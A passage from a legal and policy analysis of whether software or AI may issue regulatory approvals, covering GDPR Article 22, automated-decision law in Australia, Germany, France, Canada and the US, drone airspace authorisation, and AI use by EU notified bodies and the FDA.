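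But Brkan's argument works for groups with identifiable members. Her examples include police software that increases monitoring of an area, which affects all its residents, and software that sets a price for customers in a certain income bracket. The residents and customers already exist, and data about them can determine who is in the group. Some of the people who will board an airliner over the next thirty years have not been born. The certification software holds no data about its future passengers and has not categorized them. An effect on an open class of people, however grave, is not a decision concerning an identified or identifiable person.

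Brkan herself puts automated decisions that involve no personal data, such as high-frequency trading, outside Article 22. Purtova's article is also doubtful support, because she was partly warning that data-protection law would become impossible to maintain if it applied to everything.

The drafting history also suggests that passengers do not have this right. The 1995 directive gave it to "every person", and *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reports that some lawyers took this to include people the deciding firm could not identify. The GDPR instead gives the right to "the data subject". In Bygrave's view, even the older wording required the decision to be based on a profile of the person objecting to it.

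The safeguards in Article 22 also work only if the controller can find the person affected and reconsider their case. EASA could not inform future passengers about the decision or ask for their explicit consent. If one passenger demanded human intervention and another was content with the software, the agency could hardly issue a separate type certificate for each. Legislators would not have chosen these safeguards to protect people the controller cannot identify.

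The reply is convincing as an interpretation of Article 22, but it does not address the underlying complaint. That complaint is a good reason for another law to require a person to review the approval.

Sometimes, however, the patient is known in advance. EU device law allows a national authority to authorise a device that has not gone through the normal assessment, including for a single patient. The hospital or manufacturer may make the request, but the decision depends partly on the patient's health, and a refusal may deny that patient treatment. Article 22 probably applies if software alone decides, even though the authorisation is formally for a product.

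### A diagnostic device and the decisions it makes

Suppose a notified body certifies a program that reads chest scans. The certificate contains nothing about any particular patient. A hospital then installs the program. It reads the scan of a patient named Daniel, marks it normal and closes his referral before any radiologist has seen the scan.

The program has now used Daniel's health data to make a decision about him that may keep him from treatment. The ICO's list also includes effects on a person's access to medical interventions, so Article 22 applies, together with the stricter rule on sensitive data. The hospital, which will normally be the controller, needs either Daniel's explicit consent or a suitable law. The device's CE marking does not meet this requirement, because it permits the program's sale but does not authorise hospitals to let it decide alone.

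If the program only circles a shadow and a radiologist then reads the scan properly, the decision is the radiologist's. Many hospitals could have both arrangements at once. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a study of how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, warns that an organisation may automate decisions for some people even though human input looks adequate overall. For example, a program might close 60% of cases by itself and send the other 40% to radiologists. The hospital could truthfully report that its radiologists decide thousands of cases a month, but if Daniel was in the 60%, no radiologist decided his. According to the ICO, checking a sample of the closed cases wouldn't be enough either, because the decisions about unchecked patients would still lack meaningful human involvement.

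The certificate and Article 22 therefore deal with different errors. The program may be accurate enough to approve even if it gets 1% of scans wrong. At a hospital that runs 10,000 scans a year, that would mean 100 patients with wrong results, each of whom would have wanted a person to check the scan. Human review by the notified body cannot catch those errors because it happens before the scans are taken.

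An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart rhythm and delivers shocks without human involvement. Read literally, the right seems to cover each shock, since it is a solely automated decision with a very significant effect. But making the device wait for a cardiologist would be unreasonable. If the GDPR applies to the device at all, the patient's explicit consent before the implant is the natural way to permit these decisions.

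### Why product approvals need another source of law

The right covers approvals that determine what a particular person may do, such as medical certificates, licences and personal authorisations. It very probably also covers permission for a sole trader to carry out an operation. It does not cover the type certificate of an airliner or the certificate of a mass-market device, even though a mistake in either can harm far more people.

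A court could read Article 22 broadly enough to cover more decisions about one-person companies, but it could not easily turn the article into a product-safety rule. A manufacturer has no reason to complain when software wrongly approves its product, and the people it may injure are unknown. A useful duty of human review would have to bind the approver even when nobody complains.

The pending reform will not provide such a right. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, the member states want to add a provision on pseudonymisation and on when a person is identifiable. The provision may affect whether coded trial records count as personal data, but it would not give passengers a right over a type certificate. If the approver is a public authority, the law that gives it the power to approve is a better place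 to look for such a right.

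## May a public authority let software issue an approval?

Statutes usually give approval powers to a named office-holder, such as the FAA Administrator. No Administrator could personally decide every application, so the law lets officials act on the office-holder's behalf. English courts have accepted this for ministers since *Carltona* (1943), where the court reasoned that the minister remains answerable to Parliament for what the officials do and for choosing them well. Nobody can question or discipline a computer program, so it is doubtful that a power to act through staff includes a power to act through software.

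Legislators can remove the doubt by expressly authorising automated decisions. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer decide benefit claims if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's federal drafting office, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, treats express authority in legislation as essential for any system that itself makes an administrative decision. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the legislation must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility for the decision. The office tells departments to take legal advice before they automate anything that involves judgement. Its examples include whether to grant a licence and whether someone has appropriate qualifications, decisions that make up much of aviation licensing.

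This requirement does not cover software that only summarises a file or recommends an outcome. An authority can therefore stay within its powers by having an official issue the approval, even if the official does little else.

### A decision that nobody had made

In an Australian tax case, a computer produced an official document without such authority. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. In December 2014, the official handling the request typed some details into a computer template, and the system generated and sent a letter that the official never read. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43, which it described as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later decided that he still owed most of the interest.

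All three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) thought the letter naturally meant what Pintarich had taken it to mean. He lost because two of them held that a decision to waive the interest required both reaching a conclusion through a mental process and expressing it outwardly. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to waive so much, so no decision had been made despite the letter. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

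Suppose an authority's software emails Northline its drone waiver, but no official has considered the application and no statute lets software decide. On the majority's reasoning, Northline might have no waiver. It could find out only after months of flying, and it would bear the consequences of the authority's shortcut.

Justice Kerr, who dissented, thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking. He argued that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static", because automated systems now produce decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the office was following its normal practice and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. This test is much fairer to Northline but worse for people under the flight path, because a waiver that nobody had considered would remain effective until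 someone challenged it.

*Pintarich* leaves open the possibility that software can make a decision. The majority called the facts unusual and accepted that their two-part test might not suit every issue. The software in that case only filled in a form letter and did not assess anything. Still, the case is a strong reason to obtain express statutory authority before letting software issue approvals, because a statute can provide that the software's output counts as the official's decision whether or not anyone considered the matter.

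### Permission only where the law leaves no discretion

Germany's general rule is stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". An authority has discretion if it may choose the outcome once the legal conditions are met. It has a margin of assessment if the law gives it the last word on whether a condition is met, so that courts check only whether it stayed within proper limits. Marking a state examination is a common example.

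Ludwigs and Velling, two German legal scholars, date the provision to 1 January 2017. A typical use is the fee that funds public broadcasting. Under *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, broadcasters may issue fee notices automatically, again only where the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment.

If American aviation law contained section 35a, software could not grant Northline's waiver, because the Administrator *may* grant one and so has discretion. A type certificate is harder to classify. The Administrator *shall* issue it once the required findings are made, so there is no discretion over the outcome. Deciding whether an aircraft is properly designed takes a great deal of expert judgement, but the authority has a margin of assessment only if the courts must defer to that judgement. If they need not, section 35a would allow a statute to automate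 the certification of an airliner but would not let software waive a rule for a small drone. The German test depends on how much freedom the law gives the authority, which is a poor guide to how difficult or dangerous the decision is.

German law has other ways to bring unusual cases to an official. According to Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, most of the federal states have adopted section 35a, while tax and social law allow full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Under the version adopted by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021), a state parliament, an authority that uses automatic systems must also take account of relevant facts that the applicant supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. If a drone operator noted that the landing site floods in winter, for example, the authority would need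 a way to identify that note and get it to a person who can use it.

### Reasons the authority must be able to give

French law puts more weight on explanation. In 2018 the French parliament expanded when an authority may make an individual decision by algorithm alone, and a group of senators challenged the law. The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel) upheld it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (2018), relying on several safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain its main features. If it cannot do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not let the algorithm decide alone. The person must also be able to appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

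The Council's best-known condition is that an authority may not base a decision solely on self-learning software that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This follows from the authority's duty to understand the system well enough to explain, in detail and in intelligible form, how it treated the person concerned. The wording on explanation came from *Amendement n° CL237*, by the bill's rapporteur, Forteza (2018).

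The ban on self-revision is relatively easy to satisfy because developers usually fix an AI model's contents after training and before release, so an authority could test and validate each version before use. Explaining in detail how a large model treated one application is much harder. Even the model's developers only partly understand how it works, so an authority could comply fully with the ban and still be unable to let the model decide.

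The French statute concerned personal data, so the ruling does not directly settle how an authority may decide a manufacturer's application. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is more useful to a manufacturer because it gives every person, including a company, the right to good administration by EU institutions and agencies. These bodies must hear a person before taking an individual measure that would adversely affect that person, give access to the file and state reasons for their decisions. If EASA refuses a type certificate, it must give reasons clear enough for the manufacturer to understand the refusal and for a court to review it. Article 41 does not itself bind national authorities, but the EU courts recognise good administration as a general principle of EU law, and national law usually imposes its own duty to give reasons.

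Article 41 does not expressly require a human to write the reasons. AI can write them fluently, and human authorship does not guarantee good ones. But the reasons must be those on which the authority acted. If one program rejects an application because of a statistical score and another then writes a plausible engineering explanation, the manufacturer will spend its appeal contesting reasons that did not lead to the rejection.

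Like the safeguards in Article 22, these duties help with wrongful refusals far more than with wrongful approvals. Even people who are refused may not know that software was involved. France's national ombudsman, the Defender of Rights (2025), found that authorities were partly or fully automating a growing number of individual decisions, but it still received few complaints about this. It attributed the low number partly to people being unable to see how an authority reached its decision.

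### A human decision above a certain level of risk

Canada's test is closer to what a safety regulator would want because it starts from the harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated systems into four impact levels. The effects of a level I decision are likely to be slight, brief and reversible. Level II effects are moderate and probably short-term, level III effects are high and difficult to reverse, and level IV effects are very high and irreversible. Departments determine a system's level with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it.

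At levels I and II, software may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must be involved at defined points and a human must make the final decision. A level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, before it operates. The levels take account of effects on the health of individuals and communities, so patients and passengers count even though they are not applicants. A system that approves implants should fall in level III or IV if a wrong approval could kill someone, but the department fills in the questionnaire about its own system.

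The directive also protects companies, since the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines a department's "clients" as individuals or businesses. The guide gives the market authorisation of a drug as an example of an administrative decision. The directive covers partial automation too, including software that only gives an officer a summary or a score. An authority therefore cannot avoid the directive, as it can the German rule, by having an official formally issue the approval.

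Canada's directive has gaps, however. Systems that the government developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt unless it has significantly modified them. Clerical tasks, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every field, are also exempt, and departments can ask for exceptions. The directive is government policy, enforced mainly through internal management, so a rejected applicant would find it harder to enforce than a statute.

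The nearest US equivalent, memorandum M-25-21, requires less. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued it in April 2025 under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, replacing a memorandum from the previous administration. It creates a single category of "high-impact" AI. According to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025), this includes AI whose output serves as the basis for decisions about human health and safety, civil rights, or access to services such as housing and credit. The output must be a "principal basis" for the decision, in the wording quoted by FairNow, a company that sells AI-compliance software.

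The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies considerable discretion. An FDA reviewer who uses AI to summarise a device application will say that the principal basis for the decision was the application. That claim would be hard to defend if the reviewer read only the summary, but the agency makes the classification and few outsiders could check it.

Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, and train staff. According to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, they must also provide suitable safeguards for human intervention and offer affected individuals remedies or appeals. These rules require human oversight in the broad sense, but they do not require a human to make the final decision, whereas Canada does at its upper levels.

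An agency's chief AI officer can also waive particular requirements. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, the grounds include that compliance would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Limited pilot programmes can be exempt too. Agencies must publish their waivers with a justification, which discourages waivers somewhat.

Agencies had 365 days to comply, and that period ended in April 2026. An agency must now stop using a high-impact system that does not comply unless a waiver or exemption covers it. The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, also has its own AI order.

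### Drone flights near airports

American drone operators already receive safety approvals from software. They need FAA authorisation to fly in controlled airspace, which surrounds most busy airports, and many get it almost immediately through the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). The authorisation permits them to operate but is not an air traffic clearance.

Most of the human judgement comes before anyone applies to fly a drone. The FAA divides the airspace around an airport into map segments, and staff at the local air traffic facility set a maximum altitude for each, from 0 to 400 feet in steps of 50. Under the FAA's *Section 10. UAS Facility Maps (UASFM)*, this must be the greatest height at which a drone could fly in that segment without any coordination with the facility. A segment under an approach path might be set at 0 and one several miles away at 400.

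Suppose Northline wants to photograph a substation in a segment set at 100 feet. It submits the place, time and height through one of the private companies that connect operators to LAANC. If it asks for 80 feet, the software compares 80 with 100 and authorises the flight. Nobody at the FAA considers the request, but somebody has already considered the main question, whether a drone at that height and place would endanger other aircraft.

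If Northline asks for 150 feet, the software cannot approve the request. The FAA's *Chapter 12. National Programs* calls the next step "further coordination", in which Northline has to justify the flight's safety and FAA staff decide. This route is open only to operators under part 107, the FAA's main rules for small drones, and not to recreational flyers. The facility can also rescind any authorisation, including an automatic one, for example if firefighting helicopters need the airspace.

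The FAA's *UAS Facility Maps* describes the mapped altitudes as those at which the agency may authorise flights without additional safety analysis. The maps do not themselves authorise flights, so operators must still apply. In practice, though, the mapped altitude largely determines the outcome, so an error in it matters far more than an error in one application. If staff overlook a hospital's helicopter route when they set a segment at 200 feet, the software will repeat their mistake for every operator who applies, and the power to rescind will help only if someone notices.

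The Canadian and American policies would treat a system like LAANC quite differently. M-25-21 would barely apply, because LAANC's comparison of two heights needs no AI. Canada's directive covers any software that relies on criteria people developed through their own judgement, and altitude limits set by air traffic staff fit that description well.

### Low-risk medical devices in Australia

Australia gives software a more formal role in approving products. Suppliers generally must have a device entered on a national register before they can sell it there. Section 7C of the *Therapeutic Goods Act 1989* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), the country's main law on medicines and devices, lets the Secretary of the health department arrange for computer programs to make any decision that the Secretary may make under the Act. The program's decision counts as the Secretary's own, which avoids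 the problem in *Pintarich*. The Secretary may substitute another decision within 60 days if satisfied that the program's decision was wrong.

The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the part of the department that regulates these products, has used this power for devices since at least 2011. It now does so under its *Therapeutic Goods (Medical Devices—Arrangement for Computer Programs) Instrument 2020* (2020). The program named in the instrument may pass or refuse an application at the preliminary stage, enter a device on the register, issue the certificate and select applications for audit. The TGA's *Section 7C instruments* lists other arrangements, including one for listing certain medicines.

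Neither section 7C nor the instrument limits the program to low-risk devices. The TGA's known use of computer-generated decisions has been much narrower, covering simple products in class I, the lowest-risk class, such as devices that are neither sterile nor used for measuring. The applicant declared that the device complied with the rules, and the software entered it on the register.

This did not work well enough. The TGA's *Impact of amendments to the application process* (2023) acknowledges that some devices entered the register in too low a class because their forms were incorrect or incomplete. The class determines how much scrutiny a device receives, so an applicant who wrongly described a product as low-risk could avoid the people most likely to notice the mistake.

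The TGA changed the process for most of these devices in late 2020. Applicants must now submit the manufacturer's declaration of conformity instead of keeping it on file. The TGA assesses each application and sends doubtful ones to audit, for instance if the product seems to be in the wrong class or may not be a medical device. If it is satisfied, it enters the device in the register within four business days. Its guidance doesn't specify how much of the first assessment people do, and the 2020 instrument still allows software to choose which applications to audit. Staff are therefore most certain to exercise judgement in the audits, and may still exercise very little on an application that looks normal.

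The additional checks did not slow the process much. The TGA surveyed applicants and others about the changes, and 52 responded. Of these, 56% reported an outcome in less than five working days and only 8% had waited more than ten. The respondents were few and self-selected, but their answers suggest that the TGA could include at least some human scrutiny without long delays.

### When the speed is worth it

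Automation lets drone operators plan work for the same day and lets air traffic staff spend their time on the requests that need it. It is also more consistent, because operators who request the same height in the same segment get the same answer. Because the FAA publishes its limits, operators can check them before applying and experts can criticise them before anyone flies. An official who decides hundreds of routine cases a day may offer none of these benefits, and might not give any single case much thought.

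Consistency is less of an advantage when the rule is wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income across the year, which produced false results for those whose earnings varied. It wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026 that would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review for automated federal decisions. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own framework, announced in July (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*).

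Robodebt's victims received a demand for money and could object to it. A mistaken approval may go unnoticed until it harms a patient. Approvals therefore need more checking than refusals, but rights of appeal provide more checking for refusals.

The two systems also differ in the information available to their software. LAANC compares a requested height with a limit that air traffic staff set after studying the airspace. The Australian software had to rely on what the applicant had entered about the product, with no independent expert finding to compare it with. LAANC is the better model for this reason, and because an authorised drone flight is short and the facility can cancel it.

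A new airliner has few of these advantages. Its hazards depend on a design that nobody at the authority has seen before, so staff cannot make the judgement in advance and record it as a number on a map. The authority can withdraw a type certificate, but by then hundreds of aircraft may be in service. AI could do much of the assessment, perhaps better than the staff it helps, but a rule that worked for 80-foot drone flights would not justify letting AI issue the certificate.

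## Who must decide when a medical device is approved?

In the EU, medical devices are approved by a notified body, which may be a private company, so the limits on public authorities don't clearly apply. Device law has its own rule, which assigns the main steps of an approval to people and requires that those who decide are not those who assessed the device. In the US, FDA officials decide, and the applicant can ask a supervisor to review the decision.

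### The people behind an EU certificate

Suppose Halden, an invented manufacturer, wants a certificate for an implanted insulin pump, a device in class III, the highest-risk class. Halden's notified body must follow Annex VII of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Devices Regulation. The annex governs how notified bodies organise their staff and work.

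Section 4.4 requires authorised, qualified and sufficiently experienced personnel to carry out every part of the assessment. For each application, the notified body must also name one individual to ensure that the assessment follows the procedures and has the right people. This individual is not responsible for whether the device is safe.

Section 4.5 covers the assessment, which involves most of the reading. The assessors examine Halden's laboratory tests, clinical evidence and risk analysis, check whether its conclusions are valid, and then write a report. Under section 4.6, the report must recommend an outcome, and the responsible member of staff must sign off the recommendation.

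Section 4.7 requires staff who did not do the assessment to carry out the final review and make the decision. They verify that the report and supporting documents are complete and sufficient, and that no unresolved non-conformity (a failure to meet a requirement) prevents a certificate from being issued. Section 4.8 requires the notified body to document the decision, including the signed approval of the staff responsible.

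A notified body may not subcontract the application review, the allocation of staff, the final review or the decision. Outside experts may do some of the work on the assessment and the signed recommendation, because the ban doesn't cover them. Under section 3.2.7, the people with overall responsibility for final reviews and decisions must be the notified body's own employees.

The final signatory on Halden's certificate may not be the person who decided to approve the pump. Section 4.8 allows this as long as the notified body documents who is responsible for what. A managing director might sign every certificate, for example, so an inspector has to check the file to find out who approved the pump.

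### Why software cannot make the decision

The annex doesn't mention AI. The European Parliament and Council adopted it in 2017, when no software could have assessed an insulin pump. But only people can fill the roles it describes. A program is not a member of personnel, has no employment contract and cannot be the "individual" responsible for an application. If a notified body let software decide, it could not show which authorised members of staff had made the decision, so it would breach sections 4.7 and 4.8 however accurate the software was.

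Erik Vollebregt, a lawyer who moderated an AI panel at a May 2026 conference for device regulators and companies, reads the law the same way. *Euro Convergence* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that he said the legislation is still based on the qualification of people, not of AI models, and that the human should be "deciding" as well as in the loop.

A notified body would be only partly right to argue that the annex just requires an employee to approve the certificate, and that how the employee reaches a view is an internal matter. Nothing in these sections stops staff from using software, but section 4.8 describes a decision based on the assessment documentation. Someone who approves 30 certificates in an afternoon without opening the reports has not decided on that basis, though the file may look the same as if they had.

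AI also weakens the rule that different people must assess and decide. Suppose page 2,140 of Halden's file describes a test in which the pump's battery seal leaked at high temperature. The assessor's AI tool leaves this test out of its summary, and the assessor doesn't notice. The final reviewer then asks the same tool whether the file contains any unresolved problems, and it lists none. Two qualified people have approved the pump, but both relied on the same software to read the file. The annex doesn't prevent this, because it only requires that the assessor and the final reviewer be different people.

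### A tighter timetable from February 2027

How carefully people read depends partly on how long they have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) limits how long each stage can take, because notified bodies' timelines varied widely and often lacked a clear rationale. It applies from 25 February 2027, but the limits don't cover procedures that the notified body and the manufacturer agreed in writing before then.

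The notified body will have 30 days to review Halden's application and sign the contract. It will then have 90 days to verify the product by examining the pump's technical documentation and, in parallel, 120 days to audit the company's quality system. After that, it will have 20 days to decide, issue the certificate and enter it in the European device database. The process can therefore take 170 days, not counting interruptions.

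The final review must also finish within the 90 days, so if the assessors take 85, the final reviewer has five.

Pauses make the timetable less severe than it looks. The notified body may stop the 90-day clock up to four times while Halden answers questions or corrects a problem. The clock also stops when the notified body needs an outside opinion, such as one from an expert panel or the European Medicines Agency, but not when the notified body's own staff need more time to read.

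During the final 20 days, the notified body may pause the deadline only once, to let Halden check the certificate's details and complete its database entry. A decision-maker who has just discovered the leaking seal could not use that pause to ask about it, but could still refuse the certificate or miss the deadline. Missing the deadline doesn't lead to automatic approval, because the notified body must continue until it reaches a decision.

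From 2028, notified bodies must also publish annual reports on how long their assessments take and what they cost, so that manufacturers can compare them. Because the reports need not include the number of dangerous faults that reviewers found, a notified body will look worse if its reviews are slow but no better if they are careful.

Renewal is less likely to uncover a mistake that reviewers missed in the original assessment, because the notified body must concentrate on changes to the device and experience of its use, without repeating that assessment. This is a sensible way to save work if the original assessment was sound.

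The new limits will arrive during a busy period for notified bodies. Existing devices must move to the current rules by the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, and the European Commission acknowledges that notified bodies have had limited capacity. Its pending proposal to revise the regulation would keep notified bodies but aims to make certification more predictable and cost-efficient. It would also involve experts from the Commission and other member states in monitoring them. That could help if the experts examine how notified bodies check the AI they use, as well as how fast they work.

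### What notified bodies say about their tools

TÜV SÜD, a large German certification company, uses an internal system called IDAS (Intelligent Document Analysis Solution), which it trained on data from manufacturers that volunteered. Sebastian Fischer, who works on regulatory strategy there, told the May 2026 panel that AI was most valuable for simple tasks, such as checking that a file is complete, comparing blocks of text for consistency, recognising references to standards, tracking changes and searching. GMED, a French notified body, built an online application portal before deciding where to add AI, and is working on similar checks.

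Al-Faruque reports that Fischer also said people must always make the decisions, and must base them on the documentation the manufacturer submitted, not on an AI summary. This was one speaker's statement, not a joint policy of notified bodies.

Fischer's rule is stricter in one respect than Annex VII, which lets decision-makers rely on the assessment documentation. In Halden's case, that documentation includes a report by their colleagues. Decision-makers have always worked from human summaries of the file, which were useful because somebody had to read the file to write them. The rule is therefore most important for the assessors, who may be the last people to look at Halden's own test results.

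Search and completeness checks are usually harmless, but if a reviewer searches the file for "leak" and the test report uses the phrase "loss of seal integrity", a poor search tool might miss it. A better tool would find it, and might well be more reliable than a tired reader two thousand pages into the file. The reviewer needs a way to tell which kind of tool they have.

Some staff may already use AI for more than clerical work. Vollebregt said he could tell when auditors had adopted it, because their questions became more polished and more numerous. That might mean that they were examining files more thoroughly, or only that AI had made questions easier to write. He also imagined manufacturers' and notified bodies' AI systems settling simple matters between themselves and escalating the rest to people. Annex VII leaves room for AI systems to settle whether a page is missing, but not whether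 Halden has resolved a non-conformity, because section 4.7 gives that check to the final reviewers.

AI could also add scrutiny where the law requires little. For class IIa devices and many in class IIb, the notified body assesses the technical documentation of only a representative sample, so a device can go on sale without anyone there having read its file. Software could read every file and send the doubtful ones to an assessor, and people would still make the same decisions they make now.

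### Who decides at the FDA

To sell the pump in the US, Halden would need the FDA's permission. Most devices that need permission use the 510(k) route, one of the agency's three main routes. Reviewers on this route judge whether a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one by comparing intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Current AI is well suited to much of this comparison.

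The De Novo route is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The FDA must decide whether measures such as performance standards and labelling would give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. A mistake can affect later devices, because their manufacturers may use the first device as the comparison in their own 510(k) submissions. Halden's high-risk implant would normally need premarket approval, the most demanding of the three routes.

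The device provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act give these decisions to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The Secretary has delegated them to the FDA commissioner, who has delegated most of them to officials in the agency's device centre. Accredited outside organisations may review some 510(k) submissions, but the FDA still decides. The device provisions have no equivalent of the Australian provision that treats a computer's decision as the Secretary's own.

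Section 517A of the statute requires the FDA to provide a substantive summary of the scientific and regulatory reasons for significant decisions on all three routes. The summary must cover any significant disagreements and how officials resolved them, and the applicant can request a copy. FDA regulations also require the file to include the recommendations and decisions of the individual employees responsible. The author of each document in the file must sign and date it, so a reviewer who files an AI-drafted memo presumably has to sign it as their own.

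If the FDA refuses the pump, Halden has 30 days to request supervisory review under section 517A. Someone at least one level above "the individual who made the significant decision" may reconsider the refusal. The FDA must normally answer within 45 days, or within 30 days of a meeting if Halden asks for one. A broader regulation, 21 CFR 10.75, lets interested outsiders ask a supervisor to review a decision by any FDA employee except the commissioner. The supervisor works from the existing file, and the case returns to a lower level if someone presents new information.

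These provisions assume that a person made the decision. If software alone had approved or refused the pump, there would be no such person and no supervisor above them. This is a good argument that the FDA needs new legislation before it can let AI decide. But it is weaker than the argument from Annex VII, because a rule about appeals may only describe how the agency worked when Congress wrote it. The FDA could also name the official who released the software's result as the decision-maker.

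The applicant's rights can expose some AI errors. Skadden advises companies to examine FDA letters for AI-generated reasoning. If a refusal relied on a study that doesn't exist, Halden's scientists would probably notice, and a supervisor could correct the error. These rights, like other rights of appeal, are little help if an invented study made the pump look safer.

### From Elsa to HALO

In June 2025, the FDA launched Elsa, a chatbot that helps staff read, write and summarise. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found it accurate and helpful while others received wrong answers. Later that month, officials said they had taken steps to ensure that Elsa would not hallucinate, or invent information, according to RAPS's *FDA says Elsa can't hallucinate, unlikely to ever*.

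Three FDA employees told CNN in July that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, had cited studies that did not exist and misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One warned that anything staff lacked the time to check was unreliable. Elsa also could not open many of the documents needed to judge the safety of drugs and devices, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025). The commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, replied that staff did not have to use AI.

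In December 2025 the FDA gave all its staff access to agentic AI, which can plan and carry out multistep tasks. More than 70% of staff were already using Elsa voluntarily. The FDA listed premarket review and "review validation" among the uses of these agents. If validation includes checking a colleague's review, one AI system could end up checking work that another had drafted.

Elsa 4.0 followed in May 2026, together with a data platform called HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). The FDA had combined more than 40 sources of applications and other data in HALO and begun to connect it to Elsa. Staff could therefore query the agency's records without uploading documents to each chat.

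This addresses a serious weakness of the first version. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. With one query, the reviewer could search earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, clinical evidence and reports of harm. For Halden's pump, that search might find a leak in a similar device that the reviewer had never heard of.

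But choosing and uploading the documents was also a human step. A reviewer who had selected 12 reports knew Elsa was working from those 12, while one who asks a question across the whole platform may not know what the search left out. Athni also warns that errors in retrieval or synthesis can now spread through the review instead of remaining in a single query.

The errors reported in 2025 are a poor guide to Elsa's current accuracy, because the FDA has since replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, and AI models in general have improved greatly. No public audit appears to give Elsa's current error rate or show how many of its errors FDA reviewers catch. GAO's *FDA* (2026), a February report by Congress's auditors, covers the agency's responsibilities, its funding, and its trouble recruiting, keeping and training staff, which is only indirectly relevant to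 AI.

### Can the staff verify everything?

The FDA promises that its experts verify Elsa's work, but it also expects the tool to save them a lot of time. For some kinds of error, experts can check the work and still save time. If Elsa cites a study, a reviewer can look it up in a minute, which is far quicker than finding it unaided.

To be sure that Elsa has left nothing important out of a summary, an FDA reviewer has to read the documents it summarised, and then the summary has saved little time.

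Some AI conclusions may be hard for people to check. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Steven Musser, a senior food safety official, as saying that AI is good at "drawing conclusions that we as humans cannot see". He was praising the technology and was not discussing device approvals. But a reviewer who cannot see how the evidence leads to a conclusion can verify only that the software produced it.

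Verification also takes staff. Athni reports that the health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and began rehiring some in May. An industry adviser quoted by Medical Device Network said most reviewers kept their jobs. But *FDA’s AI tool for medical devices struggles with simple tasks*, a 2025 news report, described the loss of much of the support that helped device reviewers decide on time.

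The device centre has since been hiring fast, which its director called a "recruiting tear" in RAPS's *Tarver*. The FDA as a whole still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). New staff will help only once they know enough to disagree with the software. Athni worries that reviewers who repeatedly let AI synthesise the evidence will gradually lose that ability, and new recruits might never acquire it. The experimental evidence on such deskilling is a separate matter, but the FDA is taking that risk while many of its staff are new.

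It is also unclear who is in charge of the agency's AI. Makary and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had both left by July 2026. That month, a former FDA official said she could not tell how the agency now governed its AI work (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The FDA has since created a senior post for AI and technology and set up two councils to oversee and support its use of AI. Boston 25 News' *FDA fills four senior roles* reports that the post went to Jared Seehafer. But the agency still has no permanent commissioner, and at the start of December it was about to change acting commissioners again, according to RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner*.

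In November the FDA described AI's role in reviews and inspections as "assistive", according to the National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). A later commissioner could change this policy. Hogan Lovells reports that officials at a conference in May said AI was not making regulatory decisions "today", but would not rule it out for the future.

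### What a signature guarantees

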